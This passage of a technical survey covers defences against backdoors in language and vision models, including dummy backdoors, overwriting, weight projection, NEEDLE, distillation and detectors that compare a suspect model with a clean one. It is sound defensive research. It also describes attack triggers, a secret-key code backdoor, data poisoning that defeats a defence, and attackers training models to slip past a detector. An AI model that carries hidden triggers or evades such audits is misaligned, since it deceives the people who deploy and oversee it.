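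The similarity could reflect similar answers, since both backdoors make the model comply. Iwahana and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For four of 99 requests, the two triggers led to clearly different answers, but the changes in the middle and later layers were still similar. They also compared the backdoors with GCG, which automatically searches for a string that makes a model comply without changing its weights. On 16 requests where all three methods produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors' changes were more similar to each other than to GCG's. Similar answers therefore don't seem to explain all of the similarity, though both samples are small.

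The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three unknown triggers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
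| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The dummy backdoor did not make this model less helpful, whereas BEEAR, which reached 8.1%, lowered the helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59. In Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the dummy backdoor left an ASR of 3% or less for all three triggers, but Mistral became somewhat less helpful.

The attacker's training may already have made the model sensitive to odd words in general. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" worked on 33% of requests before the defender had planted anything, compared with 5% for requests without a trigger. If so, teaching the model to refuse requests with one odd word might be enough to weaken its response to another. This can't be the whole explanation, because the defence also worked in the models with the other two backdoors, where "BadMagic" had little effect before planting. Training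 the model to refuse "BadMagic" requests without planting the backdoor first would show how much the planting adds.

The method also worked for other attack goals when the planted backdoor had the same goal as the attacker's. In one test, the attacker's trigger made models give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Removing a planted backdoor with the same goal raised Llama's accuracy on problems containing the attacker's trigger from 2% to 70.5%.

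A planted backdoor worked poorly as a stand-in when its goal differed from the attacker's. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that makes the model insult the user, then tested whether removing it would also remove a second backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers. The second backdoor's attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but did not fall in Mistral. They suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different goals when the attacker's goal is unknown, though this would take longer and might make the model less useful.

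### Overwriting the attacker's backdoor

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to do without any knowledge of the trigger or the harm. Their method, Locphylax, plants two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both make the model give the harmless reply "What can I say". An additional loss pulls the final-layer hidden states for the two triggers together:

L_cluster = mean ‖h₁ − μ₁‖² + mean ‖h₂ − μ₂‖² + mean ‖h₁ − μ₂‖² + mean ‖h₂ − μ₁‖²

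Here h₁ is the state for an input with the first trigger, μ₁ is the average of these states, and h₂ and μ₂ are the same for the second trigger. Suppose each state is a single number, and the states are 1 and 3 for the first trigger and 6 and 8 for the second. The averages are 2 and 7, and the loss is 1 + 1 + 26 + 26 = 54. If the second trigger's states move to 2 and 4, their average becomes 3 and the loss falls to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6.

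After this training, the attacker's trigger often produces "What can I say" too, although the defender never used that trigger. Lin and colleagues call this overwriting. In a second stage, they train the model to give correct answers to inputs with the two planted triggers, and the attacker's trigger also loses most of its effect.

A t-SNE plot places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. In t-SNE plots of a Qwen2.5-7B model's hidden states, the states for the attacker's trigger were close to those for the planted triggers in the last layer, but the middle layers showed no clear pattern. The closeness in the last layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because states that lead to the same reply would probably be close there anyway.

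Lin and colleagues found stronger evidence by making the attention weights equal in one head at a time and measuring how much the attack weakened. Before the planting, the attacker's trigger depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended most on heads in layer 4, as the planted triggers did, so the planting seems to have changed how the model processes the attacker's trigger.

After Locphylax was applied, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 4.41% across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three triggers (a word, a phrase and a long passage), compared with about 74% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Locphylax did not lower clean accuracy. These figures come from a film-review task in which the trigger only makes the model write "Aha" before its answer. In a test with harmful requests and a syntactic trigger, the ASR after Locphylax was 23%.

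When the planted backdoor's goal differed from the attacker's, Locphylax worked but the dummy backdoor mostly failed. The order of training may explain this. In the dummy backdoor test, the model learned both backdoors at once, so the attacker's examples kept reinforcing the attacker's reply. Locphylax plants its triggers after the attack, when nothing reinforces that reply and a new one can replace it. Its clustering loss and two triggers may also help. Training an already backdoored model on a dummy backdoor whose goal differs from the attacker's would help separate these explanations.

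### When removing one backdoor removes another

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied which backdoors disappear together. They gave six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families up to eight backdoors each. These switch the output to French or German, make its tone positive or negative, change it to upper or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger is three unusual words. Gaperon already had its French and German backdoors from its original training.

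The removal method trained the model on ordinary web text, with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the passages and the text after it left unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress the French backdoor, so further training alone does not explain the effect.

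The fixed-sentence backdoors were much harder to remove this way. Their average ASR stayed close to 100% after other types of backdoor were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others.

To explain these differences, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares the internal effects of two removals on inputs that contain one particular trigger. For each attention head and feed-forward network c, they measure how far a removal moves the output for the last token, usually as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the outputs before and after. They average this over the inputs to get a shift d(c), then add up the differences between the two removals:

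CASD = Σ_c | d_other(c) − d_own(c) |

Here d_own comes from removing the backdoor that the trigger belongs to, and d_other comes from removing a different one. Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts their outputs on French-triggered inputs by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same inputs, the CASD is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0, the CASD is 0.7. Removing the German backdoor therefore comes closer to making the changes needed to remove the French one.

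In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93, where 1 means they always rise and fall together. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, it was 0.72. The ASR usually stayed high until CASD fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

The correlation does not show that similar shifts cause the second backdoor to disappear. Once a model stops answering in French, its components must produce different outputs on French-triggered inputs, and that change alone could lower CASD. CASD also compares only the sizes of shifts, not their directions. If one removal changes an output from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another changes it to (0, −1), both shifts are 1 and the CASD is zero.

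A defender can't use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires both the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has been removed. Bouger and colleagues propose defending a model by planting backdoors and then removing them. Their Gaperon experiments offer some support for this. The French and German backdoors were already in place when the team planted the others, and in the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the planted lower-case backdoor also weakened those two. But a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal would not know in advance which backdoor to plant.

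The similar form of the triggers may also have helped the removal of one backdoor weaken the other, since a model that learns to ignore one group of three odd words might ignore another. When the researchers changed the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on it, but removing the positive-tone backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only this pair with different trigger forms, so it is unclear how much the form matters.

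### Comparing the weights of planted variants

BD-VAX, which Li and Kim presented at ICLR 2026, also uses planted backdoors but looks for the weight changes they share. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the type of harm. In the tests in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, BD-VAX makes six pairs of variants of the suspect model. It trains one variant in each pair on clean examples and the other on the same examples plus a synthetic backdoor. BD-VAX then compares their weights, finds the feed-forward channels that the synthetic backdoors change in consistent ways, and suppresses those channels in the suspect model. Light fine-tuning on clean data repairs the damage caused by the suppression.

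The synthetic backdoors in these tests had different triggers and goals from the real ones. After BD-VAX, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 38% in Gemma-3-4B and 28% in Qwen3-4B. It was 0.5% or less in both models for an insult backdoor triggered by a date, but 96.5% in Gemma and 54.5% in Qwen for a refusal backdoor triggered by "BadMagic".

### Removing a direction by projection

If a trigger shifts hidden states mostly along one direction, a defender who knows that direction can remove it without further training. Let r be a vector of length 1 in that direction. Projection removes the part of a hidden state h that lies along r:

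h′ = h − (r · h) r

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1). The product r · h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

A defender can make the change permanent by applying the same step to a weight matrix W whose output is added to the hidden state:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

This projects each column of W separately. If the columns are (2, 1) and (0, 5), they become (0.8, −0.6) and (−2.4, 1.8). Both are perpendicular to r, and so is every combination of them, so the layer can no longer add anything along r. If the defender edits every matrix that contributes to the hidden state, no later layer can restore the component along r.

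Projection also affects clean inputs. If clean states average 2 along r and triggered states average 7, projection sets both to zero. This removes the difference, but also any useful information the model had stored along r.

How much of the attacker's shift a projection removes depends on how accurate the estimated direction is. Suppose a defender plants a dummy backdoor, computes its trigger-activated change and projects it out to try to remove the attacker's shift as well. If the cosine similarity between the two is 0.8, √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the attacker's shift remains, measured by length. At a similarity of 0.6, which is typical of triggers of different types, 80% remains. Iwahana and colleagues retrained the model instead, so their low attack success rates don't show that projecting out the dummy's direction would work. The direction Mahmoud and colleagues estimated from one backdoor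 also gave very uneven results on others.

### Backdoor directions in image models

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested directions computed from the true trigger. Vision transformers split a picture into patches, treat each patch as a token and add a [CLS] token for classification. The researchers computed the change the trigger causes at each layer, then used it to switch the backdoor on and off. They present this as a way to study backdoors rather than as a defence, since a defender would rarely know the trigger.

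Across 33 backdoored models, adding this change to all tokens of clean pictures at one selected layer made the model predict the attacker's class 94% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered pictures restored the correct label for 54% of them. Changing only the [CLS] token lowered these rates to 68% and 21%. The shift therefore has a causal role, but subtracting one average vector does not fully undo it.

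Removing the direction from the weights worked better. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method clearly failed against one attack on CIFAR-100, which blends a faint cartoon image into the whole picture, but the ASR fell below 5% for all other attacks. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 2.1% to 64.7%, still well below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting the picture.

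The layer at which a direction works depends on the attack. In smaller vision transformers attacked with a visible patch, changing all tokens worked from the first layers, but changing a single summary vector such as [CLS] worked only in the last few. With WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture, changing all tokens began to work a few layers in, and changing the summary vector worked from about the middle of the network. Results for a given attack were similar across datasets. In tests of FIRE, a method for repairing image models while they are in use, the best layer for repair also depended on the attack. A layer that works for one trigger may therefore be a poor choice for another, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know the attack.

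### NEEDLE protects refusal

In a chat model, the direction to remove can overlap with directions the model needs. NEEDLE, published in October 2026, addresses this overlap for refusal. To use it, the defender must know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, but does not need a clean model or the poisoned data.

NEEDLE first estimates a backdoor direction b at each layer from 100 prompts with and without the trigger. It averages the hidden states over all response tokens for each set of prompts and takes the difference. It then removes the part of this difference that lies along the average clean state, which limits the damage to ordinary inputs.

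Next, it estimates four directions that influence refusal. The first is the average difference between responses that refuse harmful requests and responses that comply. The other three capture the main ways individual pairs depart from that average. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tests these directions on 128 harmful requests that Gemma had usually refused. Removing all four at one layer cut the refusal rate from 95% to 18%, while removing random directions left it between 56% and 81%.

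The overlap between b and the four refusal directions is the length of the part of b that those directions can reproduce, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the overlap averaged 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen. With only the first refusal direction, it was 0.11 and 0.29, so a defender who checked just that one would miss most of the overlap. Insults may overlap with refusals because both replace the help the user asked for.

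To protect refusal, NEEDLE moves the hidden state only along u, the part of b that is perpendicular to the refusal directions:

W′ = W − u (bᵀ W) / ‖u‖²

Suppose the state is (2, 1), as before, b is (0.6, 0.8), and the only refusal direction is (1, 0), so the first number represents refusal. Ordinary projection gives (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal part from 2 to 0.8. With protection, u is (0, 0.8) and the state becomes (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (2, −1.5). This is still perpendicular to b, and the refusal part is still 2, but the state moves a distance of 2.5 instead of 2. If b lay almost entirely within the refusal directions, u would be very short and the move would be much larger.

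Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so protecting each matrix separately is not enough. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it measures how far the refusal part has drifted from its value in the original model and adds a small correction to the feed-forward weights.

For the insult backdoor in Gemma, removing b without protection raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. The ASR was between 2% and 5.5% for all three versions, so measuring it alone would have missed the damage to safety.

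Across six backdoors, NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, with almost no loss of ability on standard benchmarks. Fine-tuning with the known trigger and correct answers only reduced the average ASR to about 29% in both models. Fine-tuning failed mainly on a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code, where the ASR remained at 84% or more, compared with 0% after NEEDLE.

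Even a defender who knows the trigger can fail by measuring the direction at the wrong token positions. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, without refusal protection, the attack success rate was still 100% when the direction was measured at the last token of the prompt, compared with 5.5% when it was averaged over the whole response. The whole-response direction corresponds to words such as "stupid" and "idiots", so it seems to represent the attacker's output as well as the trigger.

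Refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE because they make the model refuse, and NEEDLE protects refusals. In Qwen, the attack success rate after NEEDLE was still 11.5% for one such backdoor and 15.5% for another. Fine-tuning with the known trigger instead left a rate of 0.5%, but raised the share of harmful responses by 17 to 19 percentage points.

For one of the refusal backdoors in Gemma, a plot of later layers shows the triggered hidden states back among the clean ones after NEEDLE's edit. The plot's axes are the backdoor direction and the refusal part. NEEDLE removes the difference along the backdoor direction by design, so the plot can't show whether the trigger still moves hidden states in other directions.

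## What does a benign model add as a reference?

A clean model shows how much the trigger moves hidden states when there is no backdoor. In the Patronus tests, adding the trigger word turned even a clean BERT's output by about 14 degrees, so some movement in a repaired model is normal.

Defenders train a suspect model to match a clean one, compare the two to detect a backdoor, or compare a repaired model with a clean one to measure how much of the trigger's effect remains.

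### A small clean teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a teacher much smaller than the student. In their defence, W2SDefense, the defender downloads BERT from its official repository and fine-tunes it on clean examples of the task. The student is a backdoored LLaMA3, Vicuna or Qwen2.5 model, which the defender usually trains with LoRA. The student's loss is

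L = α CE( student(x), correct label ) + β KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x) ) + γ mean( (h_s − h_t)² )

The last term matches the student's final hidden states, h_s, to the teacher's, h_t, by penalising the mean squared difference between them. The teacher, BERT, has shorter vectors than the student, so an extra linear layer first converts them to the student's length. If the converted teacher vector is (1, 0, 2) and the student's is (2, 0, 0), the squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, and the term is their mean, 5/3 ≈ 1.67.

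On film reviews with the trigger "mn", W2SDefense cut LLaMA3's attack success rate (ASR) to 2.2%, from 99.8% with ordinary LoRA training, while clean accuracy went from 96.1% to 95.8%. The defence was weaker on four-class news classification with a syntactic trigger, where it cut the ASR from 94.8% to 37.6% in LLaMA3 and from 95.2% to 46.8% in Vicuna.

The next table gives the ASR on film reviews when the trigger is the sentence "I watched this 3D movie".

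| Terms in the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and hidden states | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Matching hidden states does most of the work. Adding the teacher's probabilities helps in Qwen2.5 but slightly raises the ASR in the other two.

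This training uses only clean text, so the loss doesn't directly constrain how the student responds to a trigger. One possible explanation is that BERT's vectors are so unlike the student's that the student has to rebuild its final states, which breaks the link between the trigger and the output. If so, the teacher's difference from the student could matter more than its lack of a backdoor. Replacing BERT's vectors with an arbitrary fixed vector for each label would test this.

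### References without a clean model

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, use ordinary text as the benign reference. Their method, RECIPE, targets task-agnostic backdoors. It continues the pre-training of the backdoored model on unlabelled text and adds a regularisation term, which is an extra penalty in the loss:

L = L_pre-training + λ R

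The penalty R matters because pre-training alone does not rule out a backdoor. NeuBA and BToP plant their backdoors while training on the same kind of task. In a backdoored BERT model, RECIPE cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on three tasks from 99.88% to 8.10%.

Some defences mix a suspect model's weights with clean pre-trained ones, which requires a clean model of the same shape. Such a model may not exist if the supplier has pruned the suspect model or changed its architecture. *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) therefore makes a teacher from the backdoored model itself.

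MBTSAD splits words at random points, so that "a stirring, funny" becomes "a st irring, fu nny", and retrains a copy of the model on these texts with the correct labels. The copy then serves as the teacher, and the original backdoored model is the student:

L = L_attention + α CE( student(x), correct label ) + β Σₗ MSE( hₗ of teacher, hₗ of student )

The sum runs over every layer, starting with the word vectors. For L_attention, MBTSAD squares the attention weights at each layer, adds them across the attention heads and scales the result to length 1. It then measures the distance between the teacher's and student's results.

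In BERT with a BadNets backdoor on film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 89.9% before the defence, 33.4% in the teacher and 9.7% in the student. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.2%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have an ASR of 33.4%, so faithful copying can't explain the final result. Ding and colleagues also used a learning rate 25 times higher for the student, but that doesn't fully explain the result either, because training the student on labels alone left an ASR of 53.8%. Leaving out only the hidden-state term gave an ASR of 32.7%, and leaving out only the attention term gave 17.4%.

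Their tests also give a rough idea of how much clean weights help. Across two sets of film reviews and three attacks, all with inserted words as triggers, MBTSAD left an average ASR of 13.6%. Fine-mixing, which blends in clean pre-trained weights and then fine-tunes, left 10.9%, but its clean accuracy was about one point lower. The comparison probably favours MBTSAD, because Ding and colleagues chose α and β separately for each attack, and a real defender would not know which attack to tune for.

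### Comparing models from two suppliers

A customer who outsources training could order the same model from two companies and look for differences between the results. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this situation. It assumes that either company may plant a backdoor but that neither knows how the customer will check.

The detector searches for a mask and a pattern to stamp onto clean pictures, much as MCLDef does. The search favours small stamps that push the output towards a target and make the two models' hidden states as different as possible. The detector measures this difference with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two models are in which inputs they treat as similar.

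Wang, Liang and colleagues measured CKA at four successive stages of a ResNet-18. For clean models, it fell gradually from 0.974 to 0.872, so even clean models diverge somewhat. With a backdoor, it fell from 0.945 to 0.427. The detector uses the last stage, where the gap is widest.

Two clean classifiers also often react differently to a carefully chosen pattern, so the detector flagged 10% to 30% of clean models when it relied only on the search for disagreement. It therefore fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean data and flags a model only if the pattern's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points. This reduced the false alarms to zero in the same six tests.

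The main tests on ResNet-18 used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack. The detection score was 100% with no false alarms in five of six combinations of dataset and attack, and 97.5% with 5% false alarms in the sixth. For CLIP and the vision-language model LLaVA, detection scores ranged from 90% to 100% and false alarms from 0% to 10%. Wang, Liang and colleagues list only ten clean models per attack for these two. A single run on ten models cannot give a rate of 5%, so some of the figures are presumably averages.

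The fine-tuning test relies on backdoors being fragile, but in the PGBD comparison, fine-tuning hardly weakened a Trojan backdoor on CIFAR-100. The detector would classify such a model as clean unless the stamp it recovered was more fragile than the real trigger.

### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

W2SDefense trains a suspect to resemble a clean model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do the reverse. They take a clean public model, which they call the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations:

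L = average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖ hₗ of copy(x) − hₗ of suspect(x) ‖²

Both states come from the last token of the prompt. Because the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The detector then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

score(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos( hₗ of copy(x), hₗ of suspect(x) ) ]

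One of the test models has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model wrote without being told about any backdoor. The average cosine distance between the suspect model and its benign copy was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.0040. This difference is tiny, but it stands out because the two models match so closely on other prompts. The Harry Potter prompts can therefore lead an auditor towards a trigger that nobody has tried, even though they don't activate the backdoor themselves.

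In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger stood out, with z-scores from 7 to 205. Triggers without meaning are harder to find. Two Llama-2 models had a fixed character string as the trigger, and no nearby prompt could lead to it. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

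The result is a ranking for a person to interpret, and it has top-ranked groups even when the model is clean. An auditor who looked at the top 5% would have 26 groups to examine in either case. The two Llama-2 cases are also ambiguous, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models normally differ in what they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences were too concentrated on harmful requests to be normal, but they have no formal test for this.

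Models built for testing may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that models fine-tuned on a narrow topic may be unrealistic substitutes for more broadly trained ones. Haselhorst and colleagues created four of the eight backdoors through their own fine-tuning, but 90% of the training examples for those four were ordinary instructions.

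An attacker can train the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor. In the strongest version of this attack on the Harry Potter model, the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers. A milder version looks more useful to an attacker, because the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers and the group ranked 31st, where an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it.

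Matching two models on ordinary text may leave their behaviour on triggers free to differ. If so, a backdoored student in W2SDefense could match its clean teacher on clean text and still keep its backdoor. W2SDefense's results therefore probably depend on how much the training disrupts the student, as well as on what the teacher provides.

### A clean model as a yardstick

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, use a clean model only to judge the result. GARD repairs CLIP models without knowing the trigger or target. For each clean picture x, it searches for two changes that move the picture's final vector as far as possible. One is a faint change to the whole picture, and the other is a patch in the centre. It then trains the model to minimise

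L = L_text + 0.8 [ 1 − cos( f(x with faint change), f(x) ) ] + 0.8 [ 1 − cos( f(x with patch), f(x) ) ]

L_text keeps pictures aligned with their descriptions. The vector f(x) comes from the suspect model itself and is held fixed in the last two terms, much as MCLDef holds its old clean features fixed.

GARD cut the ASR to below 1% for six attacks on each of two types of CLIP model. To see what happened inside the models, Wang, Cai and colleagues compared the final vectors for clean and triggered versions of the same pictures. The table gives the averages for two attacks. BadVision's trigger is an invisible change to the whole picture, and BadCLIP's is a small patch.

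| Attack | Stage | Distance | Cosine similarity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision | before GARD | 0.946 | 0.548 | 99.56% |
| BadVision | after GARD | 0.588 | 0.817 | 0.63% |
| BadCLIP | before GARD | 1.174 | 0.309 | 99.94% |
| BadCLIP | after GARD | 0.107 | 0.993 | 0.82% |

For vectors of length 1, each of the two measures can be calculated from the other, so they are not independent evidence. By both measures, BadCLIP's trigger hardly moves the final vector after the repair, but BadVision's trigger still turns it by about 35 degrees, although the attack success rate is just as low.

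These figures compare pictures within one model, so they don't show how far the trigger would move a clean model's vector. Wang, Cai and colleagues therefore also plotted a clean reference model for all six attacks. After GARD, the vectors for Blended and SIG were still further apart than in the clean model. The clean model is especially important for these two attacks because their triggers cover the whole picture with another image or with stripes. Any model should respond to such changes, so a defence shouldn't aim for a cosine similarity of 1.

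BadVision's trigger is too faint to change what a person sees, so a visible change in content can't explain the remaining 35 degrees. But the attacker optimised the trigger to shift an encoder's output, and it might shift a clean encoder's output too. The comparison also covers only the final vector, not earlier layers.

### Where the trusted model comes from

Researchers who plant a backdoor can keep a copy of the model from before the attack as a benign reference, but users have to trust someone else to supply a clean model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues assume that the official copies of BERT and GPT-2 are clean, which seems reasonable for old and widely studied models. That assumption is harder to make about a recent model from an unfamiliar supplier.

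A trusted model may also be a poor match for the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two backdoored Qwen2.5 models with a Llama-3.1 anchor instead of a Qwen one. Hidden states in the two families have different lengths, so the researchers added a layer to convert them and compared the models at only one depth. The z-scores for the real triggers fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. For the second model, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was related to the trigger.

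If the reference has a backdoor too, the consequences depend on how it is used. A compromised teacher could pass its backdoor on, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues cite related work that uses a poisoned small teacher to attack larger models this way. Lie Detector could miss a backdoor that both models share, because it would find little disagreement between them, though it might still detect two different backdoors. Two suppliers might plant the same backdoor without meaning to if the customer gave them both the same poisoned data. If only the reference had a backdoor, the detector could raise a false alarm about a clean suspect. When the reference is used to measure a repair, a backdoor in it could make a failed repair look complete, because the trigger would move the reference's hidden states too.

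Using clean data instead of a clean model does not avoid the problem. Wang, Cai and colleagues added mislabelled pictures with BadCLIP's trigger to GARD's 20,000 clean ones. The attack success rate after the defence rose from 0.8% to 19% with one such picture, 69% with two and 99% with twenty. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so it did not reveal the contamination.

### Why not use the trusted model instead?

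A user with a trusted model could use it and discard the suspect one, so W2SDefense makes sense only if the large student outperforms its small teacher. On the same set of film reviews, LLaMA3 had a clean accuracy of 95.8% after the defence, while the BERT models that Ding and colleagues started from had about 91%. The user therefore gains around five points but accepts some risk that the backdoor remains. The gain could be much larger for tasks that BERT cannot do at all, such as writing summaries, but BERT could not directly teach those tasks either.

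With Lie Detector, the customer has already paid to train two models for the same task. If the detector flags only one, the customer can use the other without repairing anything.

A copy made by activation-matched fine-tuning could replace the suspect model if it learns everything except the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues used their copies only to score prompts. Using one as a replacement would first require testing whether it ignores the trigger and whether it writes good answers, since its training matched activations only at the last token of each prompt.

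## How is similarity measured layer by layer?

A layer profile plots a similarity or distance score against layer number. Published profiles often look alike even when they compare different things. For example, Obliviate's profile compares hidden states with an attack vector, while CROW's compares each layer with the one before it.

### Five choices behind a profile

To make a profile, a researcher has to:

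1. choose the inputs, such as 200 prompts with and without the trigger
2. choose which token's hidden state to record at each layer, or average over several tokens (pooling)
3. choose which pair of states to compare
4. choose a metric, usually cosine similarity or centred kernel alignment (CKA)
5. decide how to average the results over inputs, and sometimes over layers

Each choice can change the curve. For example, pooling hidden states across tokens can hide a shift. In a generative model, a trigger cannot affect the hidden states of earlier tokens. Suppose a trigger at the end of a 20-token prompt moves only the last token's state, by 10 units. A profile of the last token shows a shift of 10, but a profile of the average over all tokens shows a shift of 0.5. Pooling can also help. In the NEEDLE tests, a direction averaged over the whole response removed a backdoor that a direction from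 the last prompt token did not.

The choice of pair determines what a high similarity means.

| Pair | Meaning of a high similarity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same input with and without the trigger, in one model | the trigger hardly moves the state | GARD |
| The same input in two models | the models compute much the same thing | Lie Detector |
| A hidden state and a fixed reference | the state points towards the reference | Obliviate |
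| One layer and the next | the layer hardly turns the state | CROW |

One set of triggered inputs can produce curves that move in opposite directions. For example, the triggered requests that Li and colleagues studied moved towards harmless requests and away from untriggered harmful ones.

The similarity between two triggers also depends on whether their shifts are averaged before or after taking the cosine. Iwahana and colleagues average each trigger's shifts over all inputs first. Suppose trigger A shifts two inputs by (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and trigger B shifts the same inputs by (−3, 1) and (3, 1). Both averages are (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1. But if the triggers are compared on each input separately, the cosine is −8/10 = −0.8 both times. Averaging first keeps only the part of the shift that the inputs share, which is the smaller part in this example.

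Averaging over layers can hide a sharp local change. If 31 layers have a similarity of 1 and one layer has 0.2, the average is still 0.975.

### Raw cosine and the shared component

The hidden states of different inputs often share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101 ≈ 0.98. Subtracting the shared component (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

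A component shared by the clean and triggered states can distort the whole layer-by-layer similarity profile if it grows with depth. For example, a trigger might move a state from (1, 1) to (1, −1) at an early layer and from (10, 1) to (10, −1) at a late one. The shift is (0, −2) at both layers, but the cosine between the clean and triggered states rises from 0 to 0.98, so the trigger's effect seems to fade almost completely on the plot.

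The hidden states of real language models point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older text model. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12.

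Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the similarity between random words to a few of the numbers in each hidden state, which they call rogue dimensions. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 numbers accounted for 88% of the average similarity. When they removed it, the new similarities explained only about 5% of the variation in the old ones. In the input layer, removing the number that contributed most made almost no difference.

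They also set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most for the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. A trigger could therefore move a hidden state in a way that affects the output but hardly changes the cosine similarity.

Later work found the same pattern beyond text. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers for several kinds of data produce cosine similarities that would be very rare among random directions. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found that in every layer of the speech model wav2vec2 except the input layer, one dimension had a far higher average than all the others.

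Ethayarajh corrects similarity scores by subtracting the average similarity of random word pairs at each layer. If a word's states in different sentences have a similarity of 0.95 but random words have 0.99, the corrected value is −0.04, which means the word's states are less alike than those of random words. Backdoor profiles need a similar baseline. In the Patronus tests on BERT, the similarity between triggered outputs was a warning sign only because it was far higher than the similarity between clean outputs.

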